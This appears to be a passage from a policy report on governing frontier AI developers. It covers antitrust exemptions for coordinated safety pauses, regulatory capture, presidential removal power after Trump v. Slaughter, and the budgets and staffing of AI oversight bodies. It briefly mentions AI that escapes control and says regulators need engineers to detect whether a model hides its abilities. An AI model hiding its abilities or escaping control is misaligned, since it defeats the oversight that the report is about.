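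The September statements led to a lawsuit within a week. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini accused the developers of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay is weak evidence of one. But the case shows that companies can be sued even if the government has no objection.

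### Four ways to protect cooperation

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Both could be right, since companies can more easily discuss testing methods lawfully than the pace of development.

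| Remedy | What it would protect | The government's part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Cooperation that the agencies describe as lawful | The Justice Department or FTC explains when it would sue | Does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Latta amendment | Exchanges about listed AI dangers, including to coordinate a delay | Receives notice of a delay and can ask a court to stop it | Requires no approval, and an agency finding could remove the protection |
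| Exception for an SRO | Safety cooperation through a self-regulatory organisation | Approves the SRO's rules | Needs a new law and a new institution |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Cooperation under an agreement the government sponsors | Approves and supervises the agreement | Depends on a president who wants it |

The most specific text is *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a June 2026 proposal from a Republican congressman, Latta (2026). It would protect companies that exchange information and help about dangers such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes control. It would also protect them when they do so to coordinate a delay in training or releasing models, if they first tell the attorney general and the FTC which danger they are addressing and what they plan to restrict.

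A company claiming the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the cooperation served other purposes. Companies receiving information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The attorney general or the FTC could ask a court to stop cooperation they considered a cover for anticompetitive conduct.

The draft has several gaps. Companies would have to give notice of a coordinated delay, but would not have to wait for an answer, and the public could not obtain the notice. The sentence that rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up the market applies only to the first kind of cooperation. A coordinated delay would still have to serve safety exclusively, but the omission could invite an argument over whether those practices are allowed. The exemption also would not apply if the attorney general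 or the FTC decided that the companies were acting in bad faith. A new administration could therefore reject a pause that the previous one had accepted, which would give companies less certainty than they want.

Thomas would instead put an antitrust exception for safety cooperation in the law creating an SRO. This would protect against abuse better than Latta's notice, because the supervising agency would have to approve each restriction before it applied. It would also take longer.

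Thomas suggests that, until Congress passes such a law, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects them from antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used the Act in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries of masks and other equipment during the pandemic. Under Thomas's plan, the developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. The Act suits shared testing better than a slowdown, since presidents have mainly used it to increase supply.

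None of these American measures would protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe or Britain, which enforce their own bans on anticompetitive agreements.

### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

Suppose four developers agree to postpone their next models by six months for safety reasons. Each saves billions of dollars in training costs and keeps charging hospitals and banks the same price for the old model. Customers may get a safer product later if the developers use the money and time for testing, but if they keep the money, the agreement has worked like an ordinary cartel.

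Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He was describing companies that ask for rules to keep newcomers out and for permission to cooperate with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

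Competition from open-weight models makes a simple cartel less attractive. These models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the spring of 2026, so the leaders could lose their lead if they alone paused for six months. To profit from a long pause, they would need the government to slow their competitors too, a combination Ferguson distrusts. But companies that sincerely wanted to pause for safety would also need everyone to join. Regulators could not infer the companies' motive from their interest in universal rules, so they would have to judge the terms of the agreement.

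Most of the antitrust experts in a small survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, preferred guidance to an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that antitrust agencies should weigh lost competition against safety at all, because they lack the expertise and the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department can review a proposed arrangement and say whether it would sue, so it could examine individual plans before Congress wrote a general exemption.

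*AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm article on Mondaq, recommends that companies define their cooperation narrowly, avoid exchanging sensitive commercial information and keep making their own decisions. The last recommendation rules out a binding pause. If developers did agree to one, Amodei's evaluators could check that they had stopped work and were using the time for safety. The agreement could also name the danger that triggered the pause and the test that would end it, and let someone other than the developers decide whether a model had passed. A fixed expiry date would make an unjustified pause less profitable.

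Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The order could apply equally to four developers or 40, so legislators could require caution and still keep the market competitive. But the order would not stop a foreign developer that sold nothing in the United States, so American companies would still have a rival to fear.

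## Can an overseer of a few large companies stay independent and capable?

Any overseer of frontier developers will have to deal with a few companies far richer than itself. The companies could bend its rules to suit themselves, politicians could take control of it, or it could have too few skilled staff to do the job. Other regulators face these problems too, but a banking supervisor can check what one bank tells it against information from hundreds of others, while an AI regulator might have only five companies to learn from.

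### Lobbying in both directions

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a general model for risky purposes, not on its developer. OpenAI told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, according to documents that TIME obtained. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving foundation models to codes of conduct, which suited European developers, including Mistral. Defenders of sector regulation make a similar argument on principle. The lobbying only partly succeeded, since the final Act puts duties on model providers.

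In the United States, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, and by September its lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X, which cites the *Washington Examiner*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the rules should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Vice President JD Vance said he was uneasy that the companies were asking for rules. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC raised the same concern when he spoke of moat-digging.

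Both positions would have reduced the developer's burden at the time, so they are less contradictory than they look. In Europe, the burden would have moved to customers, while in the United States, OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws with one federal law. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal evaluations are ready, even though California's law already has working definitions and penalties.

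Khan also notes that the blueprint defines safety narrowly. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself, but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harm, which impose more everyday costs on a company that sells products. The government's evaluators would develop their methods with the companies they evaluate. An agency that keeps updating its standards with them is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. None of this proves bad faith, because a company that sincerely wanted oversight would also lobby for a federal law and offer to help with the tests.

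### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Evidence from privacy law suggests rules can favour large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

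The websites may have trusted Google or Facebook more than an unknown supplier to comply with the law. If so, exempting small developers from AI rules would not fully protect them. A hospital, for example, might prefer a model that a regulator has examined, which an exempt developer could not offer.

Size thresholds spare the smallest developers the cost of compliance, and the burden just above the threshold can be modest. The FRONTIER Act would require audits once a company with enough revenue has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take about 3% of such a company's development budget, which would rarely decide whether it survived. Amuse on X worries about a lab of 12 engineers with a better training method, but the bill would not require audits of a lab that small.

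Companies can then lobby over the threshold. Officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so lobbying over them after the law passed could only reduce the number of companies it covers. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. How much they would affect start-ups depends on a threshold the blueprint does not define.

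Thresholds also do nothing about the other kind of capture, in which the regulator is too lenient towards the companies it does cover. They may make it worse, since the regulator's staff would spend their careers negotiating with the same few companies and might hope to work for them.

*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides better evidence on leniency. Esther Duflo and her co-authors found that auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically understated the factories' pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. This supports letting officials assign assessors to AI developers. The lesson may be harder to apply to frontier models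 because experts still disagree about how to measure a model's danger, whereas a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke.

### Who can dismiss the regulator

For about 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this for the FTC on 29 June 2026, in a 6–3 decision. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning:

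1. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone.
2. An agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in the government's name.
3. The president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who run such an agency at will.

Almost any useful AI regulator would fall under the second step, since an agency with none of these powers would only be an adviser. More than two dozen agencies have similar protections for their members, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, and these protections are now in doubt.

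The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors keep their protection from removal because of its "distinct historical tradition". An AI agency has no such tradition, as a commentary in The Korea Times (2026) points out.

Congress could still limit a president's influence by requiring a minimum number of members for a commission to act, or more than a simple majority for important decisions. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes for an order, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But the president could dismiss the opposition members and leave their seats empty, which would make the commission unable to act. That would benefit a developer that wanted to avoid orders, and would be dangerous in an emergency.

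Events in 2026 made these questions urgent. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. The Commerce Department issued the June restriction on Fable 5, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. The department's experts at CAISI, the centre that tests models, had little influence on the decision. The White House had already removed the centre's director in April, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

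The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A White House official attributed such changes to poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Being closer to the president could also bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury its findings.

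### A private board or an executive agency

Wilf-Townsend concludes that the Slaughter decision strengthens the case for private overseers. Supporters used to emphasise speed and pay, but now they can also argue that a president cannot dismiss a private auditor. The government would still grant and review the overseers' licences, but only at intervals. Private experts could also check official claims. When the government restricted Fable 5, the public could not see its evidence, and the rebuttal came from the company that wanted to sell the model.

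Thomas would give the board of an industry body staggered terms of more than four years, so that members outlast the president in office when they join. The history of American stock exchanges suggests that such independence can erode. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the exchanges' self-regulation left gaps, and Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions. The SEC also used informal pressure. The private bodies survived, but much of their authority moved to the government. An AI accident could start the same process, especially if people blamed the private board.

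Others accept an agency under the president's control. Sunstein would still create a commission, even without legal protection for its members. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* calls the ruling an opportunity, arguing that federal agencies were never truly independent. Political control also lets voters punish a president whose agency fails, whereas they cannot vote out a private board.

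A detailed statute may be the most useful protection for an executive agency. Congress cannot stop a president from replacing the head of CAISSI, but it could require the centre to publish its test results by a deadline, with secret details removed. An administration that wanted to suppress a report would then have to break the law openly. A private board would need similar duties, since it could withhold an embarrassing result to protect its members.

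The EU's regulator faces political pressure from outside the bloc. After the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). He cannot dismiss a European commissioner, but the threat of tariffs could make the Commission hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic.

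### Budgets, staff and pay

The three main public bodies that examine frontier models have very different resources. The European staff figures come from Soares, and the initial funding, European pay and British staff numbers come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025).

| | EU AI Office | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €46.5 million to start with | About $15 million this year, including part of a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
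| Staff | 145, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance (July 2026) | Less than a third of the British number | About 250, with about 90 in technical jobs (August 2025) |
| Pay | $55,000–$120,000 in 2025 job advertisements | Federal pay scales | Up to £145,000, or about $195,000, below senior leaders |
| Legal power over developers | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | None | None |

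Anthropic takes in about $7.4 million an hour, based on SemiAnalysis's August estimate of its revenue. At that rate, it takes in CAISI's yearly budget in about two hours and the British institute's in about half a day. This comparison overstates the difficulty of oversight, because an overseer has to understand and test models but not train them. The shortage of people is a more serious problem than the gap in money.

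At Thomas's going rate of $1 million a year, the $100 million that Obernolte wants for CAISSI would pay for 100 engineers, with nothing left for computers. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would provide only $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would pay for 20 engineers at Thomas's rate, or about 100 people at the top British salary.

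Some experts do accept much lower pay. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. The Korea Times commentary argues that government can offer a sense of mission, prestige and unusual problems, but that these jobs have become less appealing because of the Slaughter decision and a new job category that makes some civil servants easier to dismiss. Few senior researchers will give up several million dollars for a job that could end in four days, so political control can weaken an agency's expertise as well as its independence.

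The Commission also makes staffing harder for itself by hiring only EU citizens and taking months to recruit them, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the AI Office's safety staff as 36, while the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). With either number, ten developers would get about four people each if staff time were divided equally. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

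How many technical experts an agency needs depends on what it does. On 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Lawyers can handle much of that work, but an agency needs engineers to find out whether a model can hide its abilities.

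The British institute seems to be the best at that kind of testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by the American centre. The centre does employ respected researchers, such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But developers do not tell the British institute how they train their models, and it cannot require them to. The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks, but fewer of the technical staff it needs.

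A strong law can fail if the agency that carries it out lacks capacity. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the government did not finish evaluating it in time, so Congress could make the evaluation meaningless by underfunding the evaluator. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the evaluator more money, which counts against the suspicion that it wants a regulator too underfunded to do its job.

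Britain added £120 million for its institute in October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package includes a new public laboratory for biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it free use of their models worth up to £200 million. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but a government that relies on such gifts may find it harder to be strict with the companies that give them.

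### One body for competition and safety, or several?

In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a single commission to oversee large digital platforms, with powers over competition, privacy and harm to users. A similar body for foundation models could use the same information for several purposes. For example, a developer's contracts for computing power can reveal both an exclusive deal and that a new frontier model is coming. The body could also settle conflicts between its goals. If a developer cut off a hospital software company and claimed the company was a security risk, one agency could judge both the risk and the effect on competition.

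The leaders of a single agency may also neglect one duty for another. Until 2013, Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. After the 2008 crisis, critics concluded that it had paid too little attention to soundness, and Parliament divided the work between two regulators. An AI regulator might make the opposite mistake and neglect prices and access whenever a dangerous model was in the news. If companies or politicians captured the agency, they would control both kinds of oversight.

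The European Commission enforces EU competition law, the rules for large platforms and the AI Act through separate departments, but the same commissioners are responsible for all three. Trade threats from Washington can therefore affect every case at once.

Britain relies on coordination between regulators. The CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The forum has no powers of its own. Its members share research, and in 2024 they began a trial service to answer companies' questions about products that fall under several regulators.

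Separate authorities can resolve a conflict this way. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers track people between websites, from its Chrome browser. The change could have improved privacy but also strengthened Google's own advertising business. The CMA worked on the case with the data protection regulator and accepted legally binding commitments from Google in February 2022. The CMA had the power to act and both regulators wanted to cooperate, so the case does not show what would happen if they disagreed. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forum legal status and the power to settle disputes between its members, but the government did not do so. The AI Security Institute is not a member, so the forum does not bring frontier safety and competition together.

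The American precedent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, has legal powers. Congress created it in 2010 to bring together the heads of the financial regulators under the Treasury secretary, a kind of committee that Thomas calls cumbersome. By a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's, the council can put a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did this to AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a judge to overturn the decision in 2016, and the council had released the other three by late 2018. GE Capital's release was partly a success, because the company had sold most of its business to become less of a risk.

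A council for AI could still measure the total dependence on one developer, which each sector regulator sees only in part. It would need clear criteria so that a company could not easily overturn its decisions in court. After the Slaughter decision, a president can probably dismiss most of the officials who would sit on it, so it might provide fewer independent opinions than it has members.

Separate bodies with a legal duty to coordinate seem the better choice for now, because competition authorities already work and a new safety regulator might not. The duty would have to be more specific than the British forum's. In the dispute over hospital software, the competition authority could ask the safety regulator whether the danger was real, get an answer within 30 days and then decide on access. If developers wanted to pause together, the safety regulator could judge the danger, and the competition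 authority could judge whether the pause was longer or wider than necessary. The law would have to say who decides if they disagree.

### What a national body can do about foreign providers

A regulator can control what companies sell in its country, wherever they build it. The EU can fine American and Chinese developers or cut off their access to its market (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)), and the AI Act requires most developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU. These threats work best in a large market. If a developer earned $50 million a year in a small country and compliance there cost $60 million, it would probably leave, and local hospitals and banks would lose the model.

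Thomas proposes that the United States regulate the companies that distribute foreign models. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the industry body had certified it. Individuals could get around the rule, but businesses account for most of the use, and most of them would obey it. The foreign developer of an open-weight model would have no reason to cooperate, so the duty would fall on the American company that ran the model. The government could test popular models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Companies that used a registered model would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards.

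A slow or strict register would also remove some of American developers' cheapest competitors, giving those developers another reason to lobby. Independent control over the register would therefore matter as much as independent control over domestic thresholds.

Google and Thomas want countries eventually to test their own companies' models and accept one another's results. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would trust a body that the American industry paid for, so they would give those governments seats on it. Even that arrangement would not cover a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the country or an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home. A government would have to rely on treaties and on the security of the likely targets to protect against them.
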